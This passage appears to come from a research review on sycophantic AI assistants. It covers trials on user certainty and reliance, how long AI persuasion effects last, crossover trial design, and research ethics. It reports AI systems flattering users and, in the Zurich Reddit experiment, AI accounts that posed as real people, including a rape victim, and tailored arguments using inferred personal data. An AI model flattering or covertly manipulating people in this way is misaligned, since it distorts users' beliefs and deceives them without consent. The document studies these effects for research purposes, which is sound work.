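Certainty, the most important measure for the compounding view, stayed flat or declined slightly. People who used the sycophantic assistant were more certain than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. The topics were highly favorable to finding an effect of flattery, so this result counts against the idea that affirmation alone reliably makes people more certain.

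The flat line is weaker evidence against compounding, because people rated their certainty about whatever they had discussed that day, and the study did not keep them on one subject. Someone might have talked about a friendship on Monday, sleep on Wednesday and a job on Friday. Even if an assistant's support for one decision builds up over weeks, certainty about a series of different decisions could stay level if each conversation started afresh.

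The results for humility and self-regard are more informative because those traits carry over from one topic to the next. The reported p-values imply fairly narrow confidence intervals, so an effect above 0.2 SD on humility, or on how people compare themselves with the average person, is unlikely. Rathje and colleagues found that people rated themselves above average more often after one brief sycophantic conversation about politics. The effect may have faded with repetition, but the two studies also used different topics and comparison groups, and the three-week study had no group that stopped after one session.

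### Asking the assistant to decide

Even if people don't become more certain, they may hand over more of their decisions. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) went back to the conversations from the three-week study, which included 95,405 messages from 1,015 people. They used an AI model to find requests for a verdict, such as asking the assistant to decide what to do or to judge who was right. Requests to lay out the options didn't count.

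| Assistant | Messages asking for a verdict | Correlation with session number | p-value of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5.4% | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Challenging | 5.5% | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Neutral | 4.4% | 0.40 | 0.19 |

When Cheng and colleagues compared the trends directly, they found no difference (p = 0.990), so the last column doesn't show that only sycophancy makes people increasingly reliant. A significant trend in one group and a non-significant trend in another can differ by chance. The requests may have become more common with every assistant as people got used to the study.

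The overall rates did differ, but the challenging assistant raised them as much as the sycophantic one did. Both also gave more verdicts in their replies than the neutral assistant. People may ask for more verdicts from an assistant that readily gives them, whichever side it takes.

The same paper includes 140,000 messages that 52 people donated from their own chat histories. Within the same person, the odds that a personal question was a request for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. This is the only evidence here that covers years of use, but it is observational. The assistants and the users' lives also changed over that time, which could explain some of the rise.

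### Twenty-eight days of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a 28-day trial in which people used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial's first report, which found that the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Lonely people may chat more, so the second result isn't evidence of a dose effect.

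In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) later analysed a different outcome from the trial. On the first and last days, people said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both a chatbot and a person.

| Conversations | Would choose a chatbot, day 1 and day 28 | Would choose a person, day 1 and day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
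| Open-ended | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Daily use changed preferences only when people could talk about themselves. Preferences in the open-ended group, which is the closest to ordinary use, shifted towards the chatbot nearly as much as those in the group with personal prompts.

However, these results call for caution because the groups already differed on day 1, when 31.6% of one group and 20.2% of another favoured a chatbot. With random assignment and about 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The most likely reason is that the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues excluded people for missing daily tasks or using the chatbot too little, among other things, and the assigned topic may have influenced who kept going. They adjusted for people's starting preferences,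 but the groups may have differed in other ways.

Two surveys also can't show whether the shift built up over four weeks or happened in the first few days. Preferences can evidently change a lot after one conversation. In separate experiments, Shi and colleagues had people chat for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

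People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer a chatbot at the end of the trial. But people who confide more also give the chatbot more feelings to validate, and the trial did not vary sycophancy, so it does not establish that validation caused the preference.

### Four weeks on the same subject

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults had four weekly conversations of ten turns each about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept the same topic throughout, which is necessary for testing whether an effect accumulates. Each also kept the same model, randomly assigned from four made by different companies.

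The study is still weak evidence about flattery. It had no graded dose, and the researchers told the models to identify fallacies in people's arguments, which is closer to the opposite of sycophancy. They also encouraged participants to argue back. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished and 770 remained after quality checks, so people who disliked arguing with an AI every week had probably dropped out. The paper presents the data for others to use and reports no trend in opinions.

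Its questions also left at least one answer hard to interpret. After each conversation, people rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. In one published example, a person answered 100 to the first question and 50 to the second. The conversation may have strengthened this person's view, or they may have read the question differently. Asking directly about the belief each time would have avoided this ambiguity.

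In another month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI in conversation rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. They may have become more deferential, but the AI may also have been right more often than they expected.

### How to test for tolerance

None of these studies randomly assigned how many conversations people had. Heavy and light users differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show whether the effect grows or fades with use, so researchers have to assign the number of conversations at random.

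One way is to give everyone twenty conversations and vary how many of them support the belief in question. The candle sellers could have 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 flattering conversations about their plan, and spend the rest on other subjects with a neutral assistant. Doubling the counts makes sense if most of the effect comes from the first few conversations. Everyone would get equally used to the assistant and have the same number of conversations to complete, which should reduce differences in dropout. The last conversation about the plan should fall on the same day in every group that has one, so that the effect has equal time to fade. If sellers with sixteen flattering conversations ended up more confident in their plan than those with eight, the effect would still have been growing after eight.

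That design measures the total. To find out whether people have become less responsive, researchers can end the trial with a test conversation in which everyone discusses the same new topic, starting from the same prewritten message. A random half of each group gets a flattering assistant for this conversation, and the other half gets a neutral one. The figures below are invented and show the rise in certainty during the test.

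| Earlier conversations | Flattering test | Neutral test | Response to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6 points | +1 point | 5 points |
| 20 neutral | +5 points | +1 point | 4 points |
| 20 flattering | +2 points | +1 point | 1 point |

Twenty neutral conversations reduced the response by 1 point, which is the effect of getting used to an assistant. Twenty flattering conversations reduced it by 4 points, so the other 3 points are tolerance to flattery. If the response after the flattering conversations had been 7 points instead, flattery would have made people more susceptible to it, perhaps because they had learned to trust the assistant.

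The new topic keeps people who are already certain of their plan from hitting the top of the scale, but it would miss tolerance that is limited to one subject. A seller who has stopped listening to praise for their candles might still be delighted by praise for a novel they wrote.

Testing for tolerance takes many more people than testing whether flattery works at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2 SD difference between two groups, researchers need about 390 people per group, or 780 in total. To have the same chance of detecting a 0.2 SD difference in how people respond to flattery, depending on whether they previously used a flattering or neutral assistant, they need about 780 in each of four groups, or over 3,100 in total. Adjusting for beliefs measured before the test could roughly halve that number.

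Research on repetition also gives a reason to think that asking users about their beliefs every week could weaken the effect of flattery. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, repeating statements raised their perceived truth by 0.42 SD when people had done an unrelated task on first seeing them, but by only 0.10 SD when people had judged whether they were true.

Some people will quit whatever the design, so researchers should keep surveying them and pay for the surveys separately from the conversations. If some people can't be reached, researchers can still calculate how much the result depends on them. Suppose certainty rises by an average of 5 points among the 84% who finish. If the missing 16% did not change, the average for everyone who started is 4.2 points. If irritation made the missing people 5 points less certain, the average is 3.4 points.

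## How long do effects last, and can one person be given several doses in turn?

A belief that grew over weeks of flattering conversations may fade or persist once they stop. This matters to companies because they can make an assistant less flattering overnight, as OpenAI did in April 2025, without changing what its users have come to believe. It also matters to trial designers, who can give each person several doses in turn only if the effect of one dose has nearly gone when they measure the next.

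The best evidence on how long effects last comes from persuasion experiments in which an AI argued for a position and researchers contacted the same people again weeks or months later.

### What remains after a month, and after ten

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed political issues with models that tried to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, depending on the set of conversations.

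Other effects have faded about as fast. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, describes an experiment in which a chatbot raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Roughly a third of that increase remained a month later. In Velez and colleagues' study, covert arguments about social media lost about 40% of their effect in three weeks.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had a much longer follow-up. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in conversations about ten British policy questions. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% of it was left, with a plausible range of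 3% to 26%. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and about a third of the original participants did not answer it. Still, someone who changed their answer only to please the researchers would have little reason to repeat it ten months later. Changes in behaviour were less durable than changes in opinion. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

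Hackenburg and colleagues note that the longest previous follow-up was two months, in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024).

Some effects have shown no sign of fading. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, had 400 people talk to a chatbot that either led them through exercises on the limits of their own knowledge or discussed something unrelated. The exercises raised people's humility by 0.187 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was the same size two weeks later. But the 95% confidence interval for the change between the two surveys runs from −0.091 to 0.092 points, so the true effect could have halved in that time.

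Effects found in the same experiment can also last for different lengths of time. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. After talking to an opponent who agreed with them, people thought the other party's views were 11.3 points closer to their own than people in the comparison group did, but this effect was no longer detectable at least four weeks later. After talking to a fellow supporter who disagreed, people thought their own party was 5.4 points further from them, and 3.9 points of that effect remained at the follow-up.

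### Turning a share into a half-life

If an effect loses the same proportion of its strength every day, as caffeine in the body roughly does, it has a half-life, h. The share left after t days is then

share left = 0.5^(t / h), so h = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 / share left)

With 36% of the effect left after 30 days, the half-life is about 20 days (30 × 0.693 ÷ 1.022). With 42% left, it is about 24 days. The effect would take 4.3 half-lives, or 88 to 104 days, to fall to 5% of its original size. A washout would therefore have to last about three months, compared with the 48 hours that Gardiner and colleagues left between doses of caffeine.

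The other follow-ups give very different answers.

| Effect | Time since the conversation | Share left | Half-life if decay were steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views on British politics, 2025 experiment | 1 month | 36% to 42% | 20 to 24 days |
| Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third | About 19 days |
| Perceived distance from one's own party | At least 4 weeks | 73% | About 2 months |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 100% | 2 weeks or longer, allowing for the interval |
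| Views on British policies, 2026 experiment | 5 to 10 months | 14% | About 3½ months, taking 10 months |

A single half-life doesn't fit both experiments on British politics, even though they measured similar opinions, so the differences may not be only a matter of some beliefs fading faster than others. If the 12.9-point effect had halved every 24 days, less than a hundredth of a point would have been left after ten months. Even after five months, it would have been down to 0.17 points, below the bottom of the confidence interval.

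A rapid decline to a lasting remainder would fit better. If 15% of an effect is permanent and the rest halves every 16 days, 38% is left after one month, 17% after three months and 15% after ten. A three-month washout would then leave more than three times the planned carryover, and no washout would be long enough to reduce it to 5%. This curve is only an illustration, because it combines two experiments that used different models and issues. If the permanent share were 3%, at the bottom of the interval, a washout of about four months would be enough.

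The effects of flattery may also last longer than those of persuasion. Someone whom a chatbot talks out of an opinion still has the friends, habits and memories that supported it. But if a chatbot makes someone more confident about quitting their job to sell candles, that confidence is supported by the friends who bought their candles and their own reasons for wanting to quit. Quitting then gives them another reason to keep believing in the plan. The persuasion experiments concerned policies that few participants could do anything about, so they provide little evidence about beliefs that people act on.

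The rate of decay also limits how far an effect can accumulate. If the effect halves every 22 days, about 80% of it remains after a week. Weekly conversations that each add the same amount would then build up to at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.80), or five times the effect of one conversation. With a half-life of two months, the limit is about thirteen times. Tolerance would lower both figures. The 2026 persuasion experiment can't show whether real conversations add up like this, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research.

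### What happens when people get two doses in turn

In the simplest crossover trial, half the participants use a sycophantic assistant for two weeks and then a neutral one, while the other half use them in the opposite order. Both orders are necessary because results can change over time for reasons unrelated to the assistants. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* gives the example of headache drugs. If every patient took drug A first and drug B second, a change in the weather could look like a difference between the drugs.

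Each average in such a trial starts from a baseline, the average people would have with a neutral assistant and no earlier dose. This baseline is m₁ in the first period and m₂ in the second. Sycophancy adds its true effect, τ, in the period when people use the sycophantic assistant. The second period also includes carryover from the first, which is cₛ if the earlier assistant was sycophantic and cₙ if it was neutral.

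| Order | First period | Second period | Sycophantic minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, then neutral | m₁ + τ | m₂ + cₛ | τ + (m₁ − m₂) − cₛ |
| Neutral, then sycophantic | m₁ | m₂ + τ + cₙ | τ − (m₁ − m₂) + cₙ |

Averaging the last column removes the change over time, m₁ − m₂, and leaves

estimate = τ − ½ × (cₛ − cₙ)

Suppose sycophancy makes people 0.20 SD more certain, 0.08 SD of that persists into the next period, and the neutral assistant has no carryover effect. Certainty then differs between periods by 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 SD for people who start with the sycophantic assistant, and by 0.20 SD for people who start with the neutral one. The trial's estimate is the average of the two, 0.16 SD, which is a fifth too small.

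Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove the same result for trials in which the treatment and the carryover affect each person differently. They point out that the estimate can still be right if the average carryover is the same in both orders. With flattery, equal carryover would be a surprising coincidence, because one assistant pushes people's beliefs and the other is meant to leave them unchanged.

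Carryover can also make the estimate too large. After two weeks of compliments, people may find a neutral assistant curt and like it less than if they had used it first. If cₛ were −0.08 SD for this reason, the estimate would be 0.24 SD.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the two groups at the end of the first period, when nothing has carried over yet. This gives the correct answer of 0.20 SD, but it turns the trial into a parallel-group trial and leaves the second half of the data unused.

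### How many people a crossover saves

The saving from comparing people with themselves depends on ρ, the correlation between the same person's outcomes in the two periods:

people needed in a crossover = people needed in a parallel-group trial × (1 − ρ) ÷ 2

A parallel-group trial needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD. With a correlation of 0.7, a crossover needs 780 × 0.15, or about 117. This comparison slightly overstates the crossover's advantage, because a parallel-group trial that adjusts for people's starting beliefs would need only about 400. Each person in the crossover also has to take part for twice as long.

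A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Liu and Zhang were able to calculate a closely related correlation for 30 outcomes in published social science experiments. The values ranged from about zero to 0.93, with a median of 0.27. At 0.27, the crossover would need about 285 people and the adjusted parallel-group trial about 720.

In one of the reanalysed experiments, 453 Americans said how much they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in a random order. Using both answers instead of only the first cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. A reduction that large would ordinarily require more than four times as many people.

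Even with carryover, a crossover can be the better design for detecting whether flattery has an effect, though a poor one for measuring the effect's size. If carryover reduces the measured effect from 0.20 SD to 0.16 SD, a crossover with a correlation of 0.7 needs about 183 people instead of 117, which is still well below 400. Willan and Pater showed that a crossover is more likely to detect an effect than a comparison of the first periods alone if the carryover, as a proportion of the effect, is less than 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial* restates this result. With a correlation of 0.7, the limit is 1.23, so the crossover would be more likely to detect the effect even if all of it persisted, but the measured effect would then be 0.10 SD, half the true size.

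### Four doses in a balanced order

If researchers rotated the order of four doses, any carryover would distort each dose's average differently. One group would get none, low, medium and high, the next would get low, medium, high and none, and so on. Each dose would appear once in each period, but the low dose would come straight after no dose in three of the four groups, and the medium dose would come straight after the low one just as often.

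A Williams design avoids this by arranging the orders so that each dose follows every other dose exactly once:

| Group | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Low | High | Medium |
| B | Low | Medium | None | High |
| C | Medium | High | Low | None |
| D | High | None | Medium | Low |

The balance does not remove all the bias, because no dose follows itself. People switching to the high dose always come from a weaker one, while those switching to a zero dose come from a stronger one. If each step up in dose adds b to the outcome and leaves c behind in the next period, the average outcome rises by b − c/4 per step. With b at 0.07 SD and c at 0.028 SD, the curve rises by 0.063 SD per step, which is about 10% too shallow.

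Researchers can correct for carryover by including the previous dose in the statistical model. This works if carryover lasts only one period and doesn't depend on which dose comes next. Neither assumption is safe for a belief that takes months to fade, since by week 8 a person in group A might still be affected by the doses from weeks 3 and 5. With three-month washouts between doses, a trial with eight weeks of use would take nearly eleven months. Few participants would avoid all other assistants for that long, and ordinary events would keep changing their beliefs in the meantime.

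### Why testing for carryover first misleads

It seems sensible to check for carryover before deciding how to analyse the trial. In this two-stage procedure, researchers test whether the treatment effect differs between the first and second periods, then use only the first period's data if the difference is significant and all the data otherwise.

In 1989 the statistician Peter Freeman showed that this procedure produces too many false positives even when there is no carryover, because the test for carryover and the first-period result depend on the same data. Suppose the people who start with the flattering assistant happen to be unusually confident. The first period then shows a large effect and the second doesn't, so the test indicates carryover. The researchers discard the second period, which would have corrected the error, and report the chance result from the first. Freeman concluded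 that the procedure was "too potentially misleading to be of practical use". Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, wrote that researchers were still using it.

The test also misses most carryover. In the example above, where 0.08 SD carries over and the correlation is 0.7, a trial of 183 people would have about a 6% chance of detecting the carryover, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. An 80% chance of detection would require nearly 17,000 people. A trial that large would not need a crossover, because it could measure the effect of flattery very precisely from the first period alone.

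Liu and Zhang calculated that in a trial like the one on welfare, the procedure's 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect 92% of the time if there were no carryover. If the two orders differed in carryover by 0.19 points on the three-point scale, the intervals would contain it only 43% of the time. A moderately larger trial can lower that percentage further, because the interval narrows around the wrong value before the test has enough power to detect the difference in carryover.

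Instead of testing for carryover, they recommend working out how much of it would overturn the result. If t is the estimate divided by its standard error, the smallest difference in carryover that would make a significant result non-significant is

2 × (1 − 1.96 / t) × estimate

An estimate of 0.16 SD with a standard error of 0.04 has a t of 4, and it would take carryover of about 0.16 SD to explain the finding away. That carryover would have to inflate the estimate, as when people dislike a neutral assistant because they have just left a flattering one. Beliefs that linger after flattery shrink the estimate, so they can't explain away a crossover's finding that flattery makes people more certain, but they may hide an effect when a crossover finds none.

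### The dispute over within-subject designs

Political scientists have recently disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, recommended measuring people repeatedly whenever possible, because they had found large gains in precision and little or no bias. Within four years, 83 published studies had cited them to justify repeated measurement. Of those, 33 used "within-subject" designs, which, like a crossover, expose the same people to more than one condition.

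Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) checked the claim in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* by running six classic experiments on 13,163 American adults and randomly varying the design. A later version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, reports that effects were consistently smaller when people answered more than once. Liu and Zhang put the reduction at about 20%, the same proportion as in the example with 0.20 and 0.16 SD. Jordan and colleagues still largely endorse repeated measure designs because they consider the gain in precision worth the bias.

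Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, are much more sceptical. Giving people the conditions in both orders removes carryover only if it is the same in each direction, which researchers can't know beforehand. Ho and Min advise against using such designs to estimate an average effect unless practical constraints, such as a very small pool of participants, leave no alternative.

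Liu and Zhang favor using the designs, with more caution in the analysis. In eight papers with significant results and usable data, the difference in carryover averaged 35% of the estimated effect. It would have needed to average 117% to make the results non-significant, so most of the published conclusions about whether an effect exists appear to hold.

That is less reassuring for a dose-response trial, which must measure the size of each effect accurately. An error of 20% that differed from dose to dose could change the shape of the curve. The survey experiments also swapped one question or message for another within a single survey, whereas a month of support for a person's own plan is likely to have a much larger carryover effect. For beliefs, it seems better to be as cautious as Ho and Min.

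Dropout is another problem. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the expected gains assume the design doesn't reduce the number of participants. Someone who quits a crossover after the first assistant provides no comparison with the second, and people may be especially likely to quit when they switch from a friendly assistant to a neutral one.

### Which outcomes suit a crossover

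The choice depends on whether the outcome is a reaction to the current assistant or a belief that people take with them.

| Outcome | Better design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | Crossover | It probably returns to normal within days |
| Liking for the assistant | Crossover | It mostly concerns the current assistant, though the previous one may affect the comparison |
| Certainty about a fresh topic | Crossover, with a new topic for each dose | Earlier flattery was about something else |
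| Certainty about a continuing plan | Parallel groups | The plan and the belief both continue into the next period |
| Belief that AI is conscious | Parallel groups | Every assistant bears on the same belief |
| Preference for AI over friends as a source of advice | Parallel groups | Habits and friendships may have changed |

If each dose uses a new topic, researchers should randomly match topics to doses. Otherwise, the high dose might fall on a topic where people are easily persuaded. Using new topics also requires more participants than reusing one topic, because a person's certainty about tax predicts their certainty about a quarrel less well than it predicts their certainty about tax two weeks later. Some carryover can also remain after a change of topic, because someone who learned to trust the flattering assistant on one question may trust the next assistant more on another.

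Fresh topics also rule out any test of accumulation, for which researchers need parallel groups.

### When carryover is what researchers want to measure

A company that has just withdrawn a flattering model mainly needs to know whether the model's effects on users persist (carryover). An ordinary two-period crossover can't show this, because every participant switches assistants and there is no comparison group that used the neutral one throughout.

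*Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2026) defines a carryover effect as the difference between two sequences of treatment that are identical except for an earlier dose. Researchers can measure this effect with four groups. They randomly assign people to one of the two assistants for the first month, then randomly switch half of each group to the other. The figures below are invented.

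| First month | Second month | Rise in certainty by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 1 point |
| Neutral | Flattering | 5 points |
| Flattering | Neutral | 3 points |
| Flattering | Flattering | 6 points |

People who switched from the flattering assistant to the neutral one are 2 points more certain than people who had the neutral one for both months. Both groups spent the second month with the same assistant, so those 2 points are carryover. If the flattered group was 4 points ahead at the end of the first month, half the effect lasted through a month without flattery.

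The same table shows whether people respond differently to flattery the second time. Flattery in the second month raised certainty by 4 points in people new to it (5 − 1) and by 3 points in people who had already had a month of it (6 − 3). The smaller increase would be a sign of tolerance, unless the top of the scale limited the second group's scores.

Researchers need to choose at random who switches. Users who choose to turn down the flattery have probably begun to doubt it, so their beliefs might have fallen back anyway. Changing the assistant could also have its own effects, like the abrupt switch from caffeine to placebo. To allow for this, researchers could give everyone an assistant with a new name at the start of the second month, including people whose dose stays the same. Some users will still miss the compliments and seek them from another chatbot, so researchers should ask whether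 participants use other assistants.

Surveying users several times after the switch would show how the effect decays. An effect with a constant half-life of 22 days and one that falls quickly toward a permanent 15% of its original size would look alike after one month, with 39% and 38% remaining. After three months, 6% and 17% would remain.

Measuring such small remaining effects takes many people because each comparison is between separate groups. For an 80% chance of detecting carryover of 0.08 SD, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each of the two groups that end on the neutral assistant, or about half that many after adjusting for starting beliefs. To distinguish a remaining effect that is 6% of an original 0.20 SD effect from one that is 17% of it, they would need more than 16,000 people in each group, even with the adjustment. A company with hundreds of millions of users could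 run a study that large. For example, if it had already decided to make its assistant less agreeable, it could move users to the new version on randomly chosen dates over several weeks and compare the beliefs of those who moved early with the beliefs of those who moved late.

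## May people be assigned to a flattering assistant?

A trial that measures a dose-response curve assigns some people to a more flattering assistant than they would otherwise use, then checks whether this has made their beliefs worse. An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) must first decide whether that is acceptable. A company that instead moves its users to a less agreeable assistant on random dates gives nobody extra flattery.

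### The case for and the case against

Supporters of such trials can point out that many people already use assistants that flatter them. Companies also change the dose without asking for research consent, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update. It would be strange to allow that but forbid researchers to give a similar assistant to 2,000 adults who have agreed to take part and are monitored for signs of harm.

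Leaving the effects of flattery unstudied can also harm people. Suppose, for illustration, that flattery leads one user in 1,000 into a serious mistake each year. A trial that gave 1,000 people a flattering assistant for a month would cause about 0.08 serious mistakes (1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/12). Among 500 million users, the same rate would cause about 42,000 a month, so a trial that led companies to fix the problem even one day sooner would prevent more than 1,000.

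That calculation holds only if companies would act on the result, which is uncertain if users prefer flattery. Under research ethics, researchers also may not harm participants just because other people would gain more. Patients in a drug trial may benefit from the drug, but extra flattery offers participants little beyond a better mood, and random assignment would give it to some people who would have avoided it. The study could also harm people who never agreed to take part. If an assistant persuades a participant that her sister started a quarrel, the sister is harmed too.

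Two further objections concern honesty. People who know exactly what the trial is testing may start looking for flattery, so researchers have a reason to hide the trial's purpose. And if flattery has changed a belief, an explanation at the end may not undo the change.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive posts in some users' feeds and some of the negative posts in others'. It hid each such post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user, so the experiment had something like graded doses. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts. The largest effects were about 0.02 SD.

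The experiment drew fierce criticism. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of a textbook on social research, describes two main complaints: users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The journal published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2014) in response but did not retract the paper. The journal accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research, but was concerned that users had not given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

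Two of the researchers had links to Cornell University, but its review board did not oversee the experiment. The paper's editor told Retraction Watch, a news site about problems in published research, that the board had presumably treated the data as already existing. If an AI company varied flattery and then shared the data with a university, its experiment could go without university oversight for the same reason.

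The tiny average effect of Facebook's experiment was a poor defence of it, because people objected to having had no choice about taking part. The average also doesn't show how individuals were affected. Facebook picked users at random, so some of those who saw fewer cheerful posts that week must have been depressed already.

### Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The AI wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and the users thought they were talking to people. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to a statement by the forum's moderators reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025).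 A second AI model guessed users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts to tailor the arguments to them.

The university's ethics committee warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It recommended changes, including telling participants as much as possible and following the platform's rules (The Washington Post, 2025). The advice was not binding, and the researchers followed neither recommendation. The moderators said the researchers also switched from the arguments the committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again.

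Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was too important to leave unstudied, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The university considered the risks minimal and the insights important. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, replied that manipulating people without their consent is not low risk.

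The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews and prior consultation with communities. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, so the experiment upset a community without adding to the published evidence.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that study participants provide a service and must know about the study's risks, even low ones. A trial of flattery can meet that standard much more easily than the Zurich experiment on Reddit could, because the trial's participants sign up and know they are talking to an AI. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, calls the Zurich experiment unethical but argues for experiments that researchers run openly.

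The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. Researchers can use this method to judge how persuasive an argument looks, but not to learn how a month of agreement changes someone's beliefs.

### What US rules allow

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with people, covers research that most federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. A company that tests its own product with its own money is usually not covered.

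Much depends on whether the trial poses "minimal risk", meaning that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. Supporters can argue that flattery qualifies because people encounter it every day. But a common risk can still be large, and twenty flattering replies about the same belief may not be an ordinary event, even if a single one is.

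The board also must judge the risk before the trial measures it. Someone who thinks the harm grows with repeated use would probably rate a month of strong flattery as more than minimal risk, while someone who thinks users discount the flattery would not. A sensible compromise is to start with a weak dose for a short time, as early drug trials do, and allow a stronger or longer one if the results are reassuring. This takes longer, and researchers would have to repeat the weaker doses at each stage to keep the comparison between doses randomized.

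One exemption from most of the rules covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The intervention has to be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. Researchers may mislead participants about the purpose only if the participants agreed beforehand to be unaware of it or misled about it. The rule sets no maximum length for "brief", but researchers who suspect that a month of flattery leaves lasting false beliefs can hardly claim that a significant lasting adverse effect is unlikely.

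In a full review, the board can also let researchers leave out or alter parts of the usual consent, but only if it finds that the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably happen otherwise, and the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants the missing information afterwards.

### How much researchers can disclose

Researchers may not need to hide much from participants. They could tell everyone: "You will use one of several assistants. Some may agree with you more than they should. At the end, we will tell you which one you had." Participants would then know the main risk without knowing their own dose during the study.

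Warning participants about flattery may only modestly reduce its measured effect. The warning banner that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested made people only 0.08 SD less sure that they were right, and a single notice at the start of a month would probably do less. However, the confidence interval allowed for a reduction of 0.19 SD, which would cancel out most of a true effect of 0.20 SD. Every group would read the same notice, so the comparison between doses would remain fair, but it would estimate the effect of flattery on people who had been warned.

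To measure how the fuller description affects the results, researchers could give a random half of the participants a vaguer one, such as "assistants with different conversational styles". The ethics board would have to approve the vaguer version as an alteration of informed consent.

### Ethics review, data protection and the AI Act in Europe

No single European Union law requires ethics review for all behavioural research outside medicine. National laws, universities and funders set the requirements, so a committee's power to stop a study varies. The Zurich committee, which is outside the EU, could only advise.

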